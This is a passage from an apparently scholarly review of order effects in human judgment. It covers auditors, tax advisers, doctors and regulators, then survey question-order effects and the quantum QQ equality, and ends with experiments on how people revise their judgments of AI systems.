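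The belief-adjustment model can explain part of the conflict. Experience makes a task more familiar, which should help people combine all the evidence at the end instead of updating as they read. This can help only when they answer once. Jensen and colleagues asked for an answer after every item, so the model does not predict a benefit from experience in their study. Even with a single answer, too much information may cancel the benefit. Pietsch and Messier describe an experiment by Arnold and colleagues (2000) in which experience did not reduce recency when auditors had a lot of information to process.

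Messier and Tubbs argued instead that experienced people are more confident in their first opinion and so less sensitive to evidence on either side. In the contrast rule, halving both sensitivities cuts the gap between the two orders to a quarter, for example from 16 points to 4. But an auditor with halved sensitivities also responds only half as much to evidence that deserves a full response, so a smaller order effect need not mean a better judgment.

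The auditors in Koch and colleagues' experiments had an average of 11 to 13 years of experience, and those with more general experience did not show less recency. Auditors with more experience in the client's industry, steel, did show less recency in the step-by-step experiment, by about 4 points for each step up a seven-point experience scale. Industry experience made no difference when auditors answered only once. The model would suggest the opposite pattern. Industry experience was the only one of several background variables with an effect, so the finding could be due to chance.

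The clearest evidence that experience can replace one bias with another comes from tax advisers. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, asked tax professionals about treatments that the law left unclear. The order of the information affected both how reasonable they thought a treatment was and whether they recommended it to the client, but the client's preference affected neither.

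Their second study, *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* (1992), compared experienced and inexperienced staff. The order of the evidence affected the experienced staff, but the client's preference did not. The inexperienced staff showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that inexperienced advisers who want to please the client have already chosen a conclusion, so the order of the evidence has little effect on them, while experienced advisers follow the evidence, so its order affects them. The study did not test this explanation, but it shows that order effects can be absent because people ignore the evidence.

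### Air-defence staff and regulators

Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick tested the model with army air-defence staff in 1993. They found an order effect when the staff gave a probability after each piece of information, but none when the staff received all the information at once. This matches Qiao and Lagnado's results with ordinary participants. The model had also predicted a contrast effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes this effect in its account of later experiments. Those experiments complicated the 1993 result, so it only weakly supports a general rule that showing experts everything at once removes the order effect.

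Evidence from Dutch regulators points the other way. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted Tetlock's 1983 murder case into a story about a bankrupt semi-public organization whose chief executive might be guilty of mismanagement. Seventy-seven professional regulators and 86 students read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating. They had limited time and could not take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement once, from 0 to 100.

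Both groups judged the executive more harshly when the incriminating evidence came last, and the effect was somewhat larger among the regulators. Yet almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. As in the experiments on memory and impressions, accurate recall did not prevent an order effect.

This result also contradicts the model, which predicts primacy for long series such as this one of 18 items. Tetlock's original experiment did find primacy, but his participants had two minutes to think before they recalled the evidence, while the regulators answered immediately. The delay may explain the difference, since the last items are easiest to recall straight after reading. No one has varied the delay with the same case.

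### Doctors

Doctors also give more weight to what they learn last. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, gave family doctors a written case about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological problem and a normal brain scan. The doctors estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a short interruption of the blood supply to the brain. They rated the attack less likely when they learned of the cancer last. More and less experienced doctors both showed this recency effect, whether they gave estimates after each item or only once.

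Chapman and colleagues considered the result inconsistent with the belief-adjustment model, which they took to predict primacy when people give a single answer. But the model predicts this only for simple items. A medical history might be complex because it contains a lot of information, or simple because doctors read such cases every day. Without a separate measure of complexity, the result can count for or against the model.

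In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues also found that doctors considered the patient's past medical history much less significant when it came first. Doctors who received the history first reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis from those who received it later. Doctors usually take the history first, so it may have the least influence in ordinary practice.

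For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly chosen family doctors and received 315 usable answers. It described a young woman with pain on urination. Her history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. The doctors were split into two groups, and after reading only her complaint, both put the probability of infection at about 67%. The group that then read the history and examination before the laboratory results ended at 50.9%, while the group that read the laboratory results first ended at 59.1%.

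The 8.2-point difference is as large as the effect of one extra finding that is 1.4 times as likely in patients with an infection as in patients without one. The shift is modest, but the study is unusually good evidence because it used a random sample of practising doctors and a problem they see often.

Primacy can also appear in medical judgments. Curley, Young and colleagues (1988), in *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, studied how people judge whether two things, such as a symptom and a disease, go together across a series of cases. They thought primacy occurred because people paid less attention to the later cases. Warning medical students that they would have to recall the case frequencies reduced primacy, much as the recall task did in Anderson and Hubert's experiment. A less explicit warning did not significantly reduce it among nursing students.

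It is unclear whether higher stakes reduce order effects. In *Presenting Risks and Benefits to Patients*, Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002) gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms one of six brochures about a treatment. When the treatment was low-risk, people told about the benefits first tended to like it less and were less likely to consent than people told about the risks first. When it was high-risk, order made no difference. People may have thought harder about the dangerous treatment, or its danger may have decided their view regardless of order. The evidence on payment is no clearer. Pietsch and Messier note that Tuttle and colleagues found recency in laboratory markets even though they paid traders for performance, but there was no unpaid group for comparison.

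### Remedies

Kennedy argued in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* that accountability, or having to justify a judgment, can correct only biases caused by too little effort, such as recency. She did not expect extra effort to reduce the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside something one already knows. As she predicted, accountability eliminated recency in MBA students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge.

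Kennedy's professional auditors showed no recency even when they were not held accountable, so accountability had no recency to reduce. She suggested that auditors are already used to justifying their judgments at work. Koch and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Kennedy's task was easier. Her eight items averaged 13 words each and came without background information, while their own eight averaged 73 words and came with a full case. Their auditors were also accountable in their daily work but still showed recency, which makes task difficulty the more likely explanation.

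In the regulatory study, 85 judges and other legal professionals also recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes when they expected to explain their judgment. The abstract lists the absence of recency as another benefit of this accountability, but the main results do not compare the two orders with and without it.

Pietsch and Messier report that Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, had auditors answer after every item and found recency only when the auditors did not have to document their judgments. Cushing and Ahlawat expected documentation to increase effort, attention and memory for the evidence. The belief-adjustment model does not explain why documentation removed recency, because under the model step-by-step answers should produce it however hard people try, unless their sensitivity to the evidence changes.

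*Eliminating recency with self-review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found that junior auditors showed recency in a going-concern judgment, but not when they used a simple procedure to review their own evidence. Auditors who reviewed the evidence were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their judgment. A review lets the auditor see early and late items side by side, which may weaken the contrast between each item and the auditor's most recent belief.

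Ahlawat and Fogarty (2003), in *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments*, found recency in experienced auditors who judged alone, but it was no longer an important effect when they judged in groups. The groups also made less extreme judgments and were more confident. Messier and Tubbs found only weak evidence for their prediction that review by a superior reduces recency.

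| Remedy | Who made the judgments | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|
| Having to justify the judgment (Kennedy) | MBA students | Recency eliminated |
| Having to justify the judgment (Kennedy) | Auditors | No recency to begin with |
| Written documentation (Cushing and Ahlawat) | Auditors, answering after each item | Recency eliminated |
| Reviewing one's own evidence (Ashton and Kennedy) | Junior auditors | Recency eliminated |
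| Judging in a group (Ahlawat and Fogarty) | Experienced auditors | Recency no longer important |
| Warning of a recall test (Curley and colleagues) | Medical students | Primacy reduced |

"Eliminated" here means that the researchers no longer detected a difference between the orders, which is weaker than showing that none remained. In Koch and colleagues' first experiment, auditors' changes in belief had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, judging from the reported significance tests. An experiment with 20 auditors in each order would therefore estimate the gap only to within about 10 points either way, and could miss the remaining gap if a remedy had only halved a 12-point one. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single claim of elimination.

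### From written cases to real work

Nearly all these experiments used short written cases with two to eight new items of evidence. A real audit can last for weeks and involve hundreds of documents, and the auditor can return to any of them. Morton gave half her participants a long series, but her experienced auditors still showed no primacy. The researchers also chose the evidence, whereas an auditor or doctor decides what to look for next. Recency could do more harm in practice, because a doctor who has just read a normal test result may not order another test.

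Most of the experiments also measured a probability, and a shift in probability often leaves the decision unchanged. In the urinary infection study, order would have changed the decision only for a doctor whose threshold for treatment was a probability of infection between 51% and 59%. Order did change the reports in the Spanish study and the recommendations of the tax advisers, but these choices also concerned imaginary clients. In practice, a senior auditor would usually check a junior's judgment first. That check may not help much if, as Ashton and Kennedy warn, the senior starts from the junior's biased conclusion.

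Pietsch and Messier found no accounting research that had varied both time pressure and the order of evidence. They predict that moderate pressure would reduce recency in a short series by increasing effort, and that severe pressure would increase it by forcing people to update their beliefs step by step. Kruglanski and Freund found instead that time pressure increased primacy, which suggests a different effect on rushed professionals.

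## Survey data on question order and the quantum probability model

Opinion polls show a related effect when pollsters vary the order of questions rather than the order of evidence, and their samples are far larger than those in the experiments with auditors and doctors. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the rest heard the Gore question first.

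| Said yes | Question came first | Question came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore's lead over Clinton was 18 points when each man's rating came from the people asked about him first, and 3 points when it came from those asked about him second. David Moore, who reviewed such polls in 2002, called this a consistency effect and attributed it to people's belief that the two men were similar. He also found three other patterns, in which the gap between two answers can widen, both answers can rise, or both can fall when their question comes second.

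When survey respondents judge two people in turn, their first answer changes their second. This differs from the order effects described so far because respondents receive no evidence and make two separate judgments. Zheng Wang, a communication researcher, and Jerome Busemeyer, a psychologist, built a model of this effect from the mathematics of quantum theory, which psychologists had already applied to series of evidence.

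### A belief as a vector

In ordinary probability theory, "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is the same event as "yes to Gore and yes to Clinton", so the two must have the same probability. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, replaced the rules of ordinary probability with those of quantum theory, in which order can matter. They borrowed only the mathematics, and the review article *Quantum Cognition* explains that such models do not assume the brain works by quantum physics.

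The model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a line through the arrow's starting point. The lines for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles. To find the probability of an answer, the model projects the arrow onto that answer's line, like a shadow cast straight down onto it, and squares the length of the projection. After the person answers, the belief becomes an arrow of length 1 along the line they chose, and the model uses this new arrow to calculate the probabilities for the next question.

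In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the line for "yes to Gore" is at 45° to the line for "yes to Clinton". The respondent's belief lies between them, about 33° from Clinton's line and 12° from Gore's. Its projection onto Clinton's line is 0.84 long, which gives a probability of 0.70, and its projection onto Gore's is 0.98 long, which gives 0.96. Answering the Clinton question first moves the belief onto Clinton's "yes" or "no" line. Both are at 45° to Gore's lines, so the probability of then saying yes to Gore is 0.50. The same happens in the other order, so the gap between the two men disappears when each is asked about second.

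| Answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| No to both | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The model predicts no order effect when someone has a settled view of all four combinations of answers, because they can answer both questions from that view in either order. Representing it takes a space of at least four dimensions. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, suggest that people form such a representation only for familiar combinations because it takes more mental effort. They cite two field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 presidential campaigns, in which question order affected opinions on political issues less as the election approached.

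### The QQ equality

In the table above, the probability of giving the same answer to both questions is 0.50 in either order. In two dimensions, this is because the first answer leaves the belief on one of the first question's lines, and the chance that the second answer differs is then the squared sine of the angle between the two "yes" lines. At 30°, the chance of different answers would be 0.25 in both orders, wherever the belief started.

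The same is true in any number of dimensions, where an answer can be a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line. Let P be the projection onto "yes" to question A and Q the projection onto "yes" to question B. The projections onto "no" are 1 − P and 1 − Q, where 1 leaves the belief S as it is. Someone who says yes to A and then yes to B ends with QPS. Its squared length is S · PQPS, where the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors, because projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once. For the order A then B, the probability of giving the same answer twice is therefore:

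S · [PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P)] S = S · [1 − P − Q + PQ + QP] S

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same for the order B then A. This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question":

p(A yes, B yes) + p(A no, B no) is the same in both question orders.

The equality does not contain the angles, the number of dimensions or the starting belief, so a researcher has no parameter to adjust. It allows each of the two probabilities to change with the order. Among the Gallup respondents who answered yes or no to both questions, 49.0% said yes to both when the Clinton question came first and 56.3% when it came second. The share who said no to both fell from 28.9% to 21.3%. The two shares add up to 77.9% in the first order and 77.6% in the second.

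### Seventy national surveys

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 respondents each, and on two laboratory experiments. According to the news service Inside Science, four of the surveys came from Gallup, and the Pew Research Center ran the other 66 between 2001 and 2011.

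The equality holds automatically when question order has no effect, so only surveys with an order effect test it. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe a plot with one point per survey. One axis shows how much the share answering "yes to A, no to B" changed with the order, and the other shows the same change for "no to A, yes to B". If the equality holds, the two changes cancel out and every point falls on a line through zero with a slope of −1. The points lay close to this line, with a correlation of −0.82 between the two changes.

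Part of that correlation arises because the four shares in a survey always add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. If the four changes were equally variable and otherwise unrelated, the correlation between any two would be −0.33. The observed correlation is far stronger, so the surveys support the equality.

Any single survey is a weaker test. With 1,000 respondents split between two orders, sampling error alone can make the two agreement rates differ by about 5 points. The laboratory experiments were much less precise. In one, 224 people judged how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. The agreement rates differed by 7.6 points. Wang and Busemeyer counted this as consistent with the equality because the difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could have detected only a difference of about 12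 points or more.

One Gallup poll clearly violated the equality. It asked whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, both banned from baseball over gambling, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When the Rose question came first, 34% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions, compared with 19% when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model does not apply here because the interviewer gave background information about each player before asking about him. Their proof assumes that only the first answer changes a respondent's belief between the two answers.

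*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could treat the background as part of each question, in which case nothing would come between the questions and the equality should hold. The exception therefore depends on where a question begins, which the model does not specify. However, Inside Science reports that the equality also did not hold when a third question came between the two, as Wang and Busemeyer's explanation would predict.

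### Getting the equality without quantum probability

Wang and Busemeyer point out that an ordinary probability model can produce order effects if it gives each question order its own set of probabilities. Such a model can describe any result, but it does not predict the equality. Busemeyer and Wang add that traditional anchoring-and-adjustment models, which include the belief-adjustment model, did not explain the survey results. Wang and colleagues concluded that the surveys were strong evidence for the quantum nature of human judgment, and challenged others to find a classical explanation.

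Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, present classical-probability models in which some people repeat their first answer. They report that these models can also predict the equality without adjusting any parameter, or make it very likely, and that the models account for the data about as well as the quantum model.

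Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the simplest version. With probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if it had come first. Let a and b be the probabilities of saying yes to A and to B when each comes first. The second answer differs from the first with probability:

(1 − r) [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

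This formula is the same in both orders, so the equality holds for every value of r, a and b. Order still affects the answers, because the share saying yes to B changes by r(a − b) when B comes second. The equality therefore cannot show that judgment follows quantum rules.

But the simple repeat-choice model cannot explain all the surveys, because it always moves the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. Gallup's poll on racial hostility asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. The share who answered "many" or "almost all" rose for each question when it was asked second, by 12 and 10 points. A repeat-choice model needs a further assumption to produce this. Kang also notes that Wang and colleagues tested a repeat-choice model that satisfies the equality. It predicted order effects proportional to the difference between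 the two first-position answers, but the correlation was only 0.04.

Kellen and colleagues reply that such tests treat all respondents as alike, which can lead researchers to reject a correct model. Suppose half the respondents repeat their first answer 50% of the time, and have an 80% chance of saying yes to A and a 40% chance of saying yes to B. The other half never repeat, and their chances are 20% and 60%. Of all respondents, 50% say yes to either question when it comes first, so a model of identical respondents predicts no order effect. Yet when the questions come second, 60% say yes to B and 40% say yes to A, and the equality still holds. Pooled survey data cannot distinguish this mixture from a single kind of respondent who follows other rules.

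*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) mentions another classical account, by Costello and Watts, in which order effects come from ordinary probability combined with random noise.

### Where the simplest quantum models fail

Boyer-Kassem, Duchene and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived stricter tests for models that represent each answer as a single line. In these models, the chance of moving between two lines depends only on the angle between them, so it is the same in either direction. The chance of saying yes to Gore after yes to Clinton must therefore equal the chance of saying yes to Clinton after yes to Gore. For questions with two answers, both must also equal the corresponding chances for "no". Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations and found that most of the existing survey data violated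 them.

The Clinton and Gore poll shows how large the violations can be. The model requires all four of these figures to be the same.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of those who gave the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore | 92% |
| Yes to Gore | Yes to Clinton | 74% |
| No to Clinton | No to Gore | 62% |
| No to Gore | No to Clinton | 89% |

The same poll satisfied the QQ equality almost perfectly, but two-dimensional examples like the one above are still wrong as models of these respondents, though useful as illustrations. Models that represent an answer as a plane or a larger subspace can avoid the stricter test, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues left open whether they succeed. These models must still satisfy the QQ equality but are otherwise less constrained.

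The same models have also been proposed as an explanation of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a description such as "bank teller and feminist" to be more likely than "bank teller" alone. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) tested this explanation in three ways, one of which used the QQ equality, and concluded that it fails.

The quantum model also has difficulty with repeated questions. In the two-dimensional example, someone who says yes to Clinton and then yes to Gore has a 50% chance of saying no when asked about Clinton again, though most people would probably repeat the answer they gave a minute earlier. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, a 2014 paper that Busemeyer coauthored, shows that the standard quantum model cannot account for both question-order effects and fully repeatable answers.

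Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested whether answers are repeatable. They asked 325 people about 12 sets of issues, repeating the first question after a different one, and report that the first answer became less certain, as the quantum model predicts. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, instead changed the rule for how an answer alters the belief, so that the model allows both order effects and repeatable answers. However, Kang notes that some of these more general quantum models can violate the QQ equality, so a theory that included all of them would no longer make the precise prediction that drew attention to the approach.

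### From questions to evidence

In 2010 and 2011, before the question-order model appeared, Trueblood and Busemeyer applied quantum probability to judgments based on a series of evidence about one claim, including those in the urinary infection study by Bergus and colleagues. Doctors in that study thought an infection less likely when they saw the laboratory results last. An ordinary probability model needs eight combinations, because the infection may be present or absent and the history and laboratory results may each be positive or negative. The quantum model uses only four dimensions, which combine infection or no infection with positive or negative evidence, and a different set of axes for each source of evidence.

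When the doctor reads the history, the model projects the arrow representing the doctor's belief onto the subspace for that result, using the history's axes. It then switches to the laboratory's axes and projects again. Because the axes differ, reversing the order of the projections can change the final arrow. The probability of an infection is the squared length of the part of the final arrow that lies in the "infection" dimensions.

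Trueblood and Busemeyer also ran a new experiment on jury decisions and compared their quantum model with two versions of the belief-adjustment model, one that adds evidence and one that averages it. The quantum and adding models both fitted well. To distinguish between these two, they ran a further experiment with extreme evidence, in which the adding model had difficulties but the quantum model did not.

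The contrast rule may explain the difficulty, because it gives favourable evidence the most weight when belief is lowest. Suppose an almost perfect alibi lowers a juror's belief in guilt to 0.02. A prosecution item with a strength of 0.3 would then raise a fully sensitive juror's belief to 0.31, but a real juror would probably dismiss the item.

Busemeyer and Wang say that the quantum model predicts order effects on inference more accurately than a traditional anchoring-and-adjustment model. However, the advantage comes mainly from extreme evidence, and the quantum model's developers made the comparison. The quantum model also does not distinguish a judge who answers after every item from one who answers once, because each item changes the belief whether or not the judge answers. The belief-adjustment model offers an explanation for that difference.

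Trueblood and other colleagues later found in *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* that models closer to classical probability fitted better as people became familiar with a task. This agrees with the order effects that shrank before elections and with the experiments in which recency faded during training. It agrees less well with the finding that experienced auditors still showed recency, although a new case may be unfamiliar even to an auditor who has judged many others.

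### The limits of two-question surveys

The 70 surveys support the QQ equality only for two questions asked one right after the other. Wang and Busemeyer expect the equality to fail when new information arrives between the questions, as it does between judgments in a series of evidence. The surveys are therefore not evidence that the quantum model correctly describes people who read a long record.

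Researchers also cannot estimate position weights from two questions. If an early answer changes the next one, its influence might last for twenty further questions or disappear after one. In the two-dimensional model it disappears after one, because each answer puts the belief on a line that depends only on that answer. Two people who had answered different earlier questions would hold the same belief after giving the same answer to the same last question. Sarnoff's participants did not behave like this, since they kept track of all the signals they had seen. Models with more dimensions can retain more of the influence of earlier answers, but two-question surveys do not show how much.

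The surveys also don't test end-of-sequence responding, because respondents answer each question as it comes. The survey questions mostly call for a yes or no answer, while many judges give scores. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* found an order effect on rating scales too. People rated how effective a public health announcement was for themselves and for others, and their ratings for themselves were more pronounced, mainly when they rated themselves first. That experiment also had only two judgments in each series.

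Testing one judge many times would avoid the problem of pooling different people. Kang tried this with a small language model, using the probabilities it assigned to the two answers in place of the shares of respondents. For 17 of 18 question pairs, the model gave one answer almost every time, so its probabilities hardly varied. Swapping the labels for the two answers also changed whether some pairs satisfied the equality. Kang concludes that researchers should check that a model's answers vary enough before interpreting the result.

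## Studies of people and language models judging AI systems

People who judge an AI system are more like auditors than survey respondents, because they revise their opinion as they watch the system succeed and fail. In the experiments below, people checked a face detector, a person detector for trains, and an assistant that answered everyday questions. None of these experiments varied where an error appeared in a long agent trajectory and measured the label people gave it, so they provide only indirect evidence about that case.

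### Errors early or late in a session

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, studied people who debug an image classifier. The classifier marks the part of an image that led to its decision, people correct the mark if it is wrong, and the corrections go back into training. If order affected people's corrections, it would also affect the model that learns from them.

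Earlier findings conflicted. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, in which people who first saw a system's correct decisions relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who first saw its errors trusted it too little. The participants chose which cases to look at and could not correct the system. In a 2020 study, Donald Honeycutt and colleagues let people correct the system and found no order effect on trust over several sessions, but they measured trust only with questionnaires.

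In the first of the new experiments, 359 people each looked at 40 blurred photographs of a face. A box marked where a model had supposedly found the face, though there was no model. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In every condition the box was right for 24 images and wrong for 16, and only the timing of the wrong boxes differed. Agreement in the table is the share of the model's box that the participant's box covered.

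| When most errors came | Correct boxes, first 20 images | Correct boxes, last 20 images | Agreement with wrong boxes on hard images | Final rating of the model (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 80% | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Spread evenly | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Late | 80% | 40% | 0.24 | 3.13 |

People placed the boxes about equally well in all three conditions. The clearest difference was that people who saw most of the errors early were less likely to accept a wrong box when the face was hard to see. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures make people warier of the model.

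But a judge unaffected by order could behave the same way. When most errors came early, 12 of the 16 wrong boxes appeared in the first half, when the model had been right only about 40% of the time. When most errors came late, 12 appeared in the second half, as the model's record fell from 80% to 60%. A person keeping an exact running count would have had more reason to trust a wrong box in the second case. The agreement measure therefore doesn't separate the effect of the order of the evidence from the effect of how much evidence people had when they responded.

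The final rating is a better test, because by then everyone had seen the same record. It averaged answers to four questions about the model's accuracy and trustworthiness, and it hardly differed among the three groups. The gap between the early-error and late-error groups was 0.07 points, and the reported spread of answers implies a margin of error of about 0.26. A large order effect is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one. If people gave the first half twice the weight of the second, the model would have seemed right 53% of the time to the early-error group and 67% of the time to the late-error group. The questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference of that size.

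For a series of 40 simple items and one rating at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn predict a force toward primacy. This result gives their prediction little support, though it does not rule out a weak force. Pesenti and colleagues shuffled the images only once for each condition and showed everyone in that condition the same order, so that particular order could have affected the result.

The second experiment tested whether an impression carries over from one session to the next. The 354 participants checked 40 images, waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from their feedback, and then checked 40 more. The model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% of the time in the second session for everyone.

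During the first session, average agreement with the model was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups, so people responded to its accuracy. In the second session, agreement was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, which did not differ significantly, and the groups' final ratings of the model were nearly the same. People who had seen the model improve corrected wrong boxes slightly less accurately (0.68, against 0.69 and 0.70 in the other groups), but Pesenti and colleagues caution that such a small difference may be noise.

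Unlike the first experiment, this one did not hold the total evidence constant, because the groups saw models of different quality. Participants were also told that the model had changed, so it was reasonable for them to ignore the first session. The null result therefore does not show that people would ignore an earlier session when judging one unchanged system.

### One rating for a sequence or one for each image

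Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared judging a sequence of images as a whole with judging it one part at a time, in three experiments with 33 people each. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten images, taken from videos of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people that a simulated AI had detected.

For each sequence, participants first rated the AI from 0 to 100 on each image, then watched a replay and gave one rating for the whole sequence. The table compares the average of the ten image ratings with the whole-sequence rating.

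| Experiment | Performance of the AI | Average of the image ratings | Rating of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| 1 | Missed someone who was hard to see | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| 1 | Missed someone in plain sight | 69.0 | 53.9 |
| 2 | Missed someone who was hard to see | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| 2 | Marked an object as a person | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| 3 | Missed someone who was hard to see | 78.7 | 71.5 |
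| 3 | Missed someone and marked an object | 73.5 | 65.1 |

In all three experiments, whenever the AI made a mistake, people rated the whole sequence 5 to 15 points below the average of its parts. This suggests that people give bad images disproportionate weight. Suppose eight images score 95 and two score 20, for an average of 80. A judge who rates the whole sequence 65 has given the two bad images 40% of the weight instead of 20%.

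The number of bad images also affected ratings less than it would have if people had simply averaged over the images. In the first experiment, sequences with mistakes in two images received an average rating of 69, those with mistakes in three received 56, and those with mistakes in all ten received 58. The sequences differed in other ways too, but people seem to have reacted more to the presence of a lasting problem than to exactly how long it lasted.

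Müller did not vary where in a sequence the mistake fell, so this result does not yet establish an order effect. The position of a mistake was also tied to its type. People often looked tiny at the start of a sequence and larger later, so the AI tended to miss the hard-to-see ones early. When it missed someone in plain sight, it had often already detected that person and then lost them. The gap between the two kinds of rating was larger for these obvious misses, at 15 points compared with 8. Recency could explain part of that difference, but so could the strangeness of losing someone already detected. Recency would give early images less weight, so it cannot easily explain why early misses also lowered the whole-sequence rating below the average.

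Another limitation is that participants always rated the whole sequence after rating the ten images. By then they had committed to ten ratings and seen the images again, so someone who had only watched the sequence might have rated it differently.

The third experiment allows a rough test of the contrast rule, which predicts that a second piece of bad news lowers an already reduced opinion by less. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone lowered the rating from about 95 to 79, a drop of 16 points, or 17%. People gave a rating of 71.5 for a miss alone, so the rule predicts that adding a false alarm would lower it by 17%, or about 12 points. The actual drop was 6 points. The false alarm lowered the rating by less when the AI also made a miss, as the rule predicts, but the drop was even smaller than predicted. The test is rough because it compares different groups of people.

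In Müller's study, the location of the people the AI missed had a stronger effect than method or timing. In the first experiment, when the AI missed hard-to-see people, it received 36 points if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks, although the instructions had said that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. An experiment on the position of errors in a sequence would have to keep such consequences equal, or a difference in how serious the errors seem could look like an order effect. Some people also noticed timing, as about 13% of the written explanations in the first experiment mentioned when the AI had detected or missed someone.

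### Beliefs about an assistant after every answer

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 participants for a judgment after every outcome. Participants did three tasks with a simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

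In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers placed the assistant's errors at random, so the experiment has no mirrored sequences and does not measure an order effect directly.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. This need not create an order effect. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 60% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen it get six of ten answers right. The assistant then gets three of the next ten right. A Bayesian ends at (6 + 3) / 20, or 45%, whatever order the answers come in. Someone who moves half as far as the Bayesian at every step also moves half as far in total, ending at 52.5%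 in any order.

Beliefs did carry over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher typically started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But some carryover may be sensible for someone who knows only that the same assistant is doing both tasks, since a system that performs well on one task may be better at others too. A rater who evaluates several records from the same agent could carry over an impression in the same way, and the order of the records would then affect the ratings even if the rater weighed every step within a record evenly.

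The finding does not necessarily conflict with the lack of carryover in Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs at the start of each new task, before participants saw any new evidence, while Pesenti and colleagues averaged over a second session of 40 images. An initial belief worth ten observations would carry only a fifth of the total weight by the end of that session. Pesenti and colleagues' participants also believed that the model had been retrained.

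Related work provides some evidence of recency. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people who judged sequential evidence often gave the most weight to the latest outcome. They also cite research by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

### Discounting, anchoring and answers that do not move

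Later in 2026, the same team reanalyzed the 7,200 belief ratings. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change after feedback. Overall, people seemed to move about half as far as a Bayesian would, but that average included the unchanged ratings. The ratings that did change moved 95% as far as a Bayesian would. Because the paper uses the same data, it is not independent evidence about how people judge AI.

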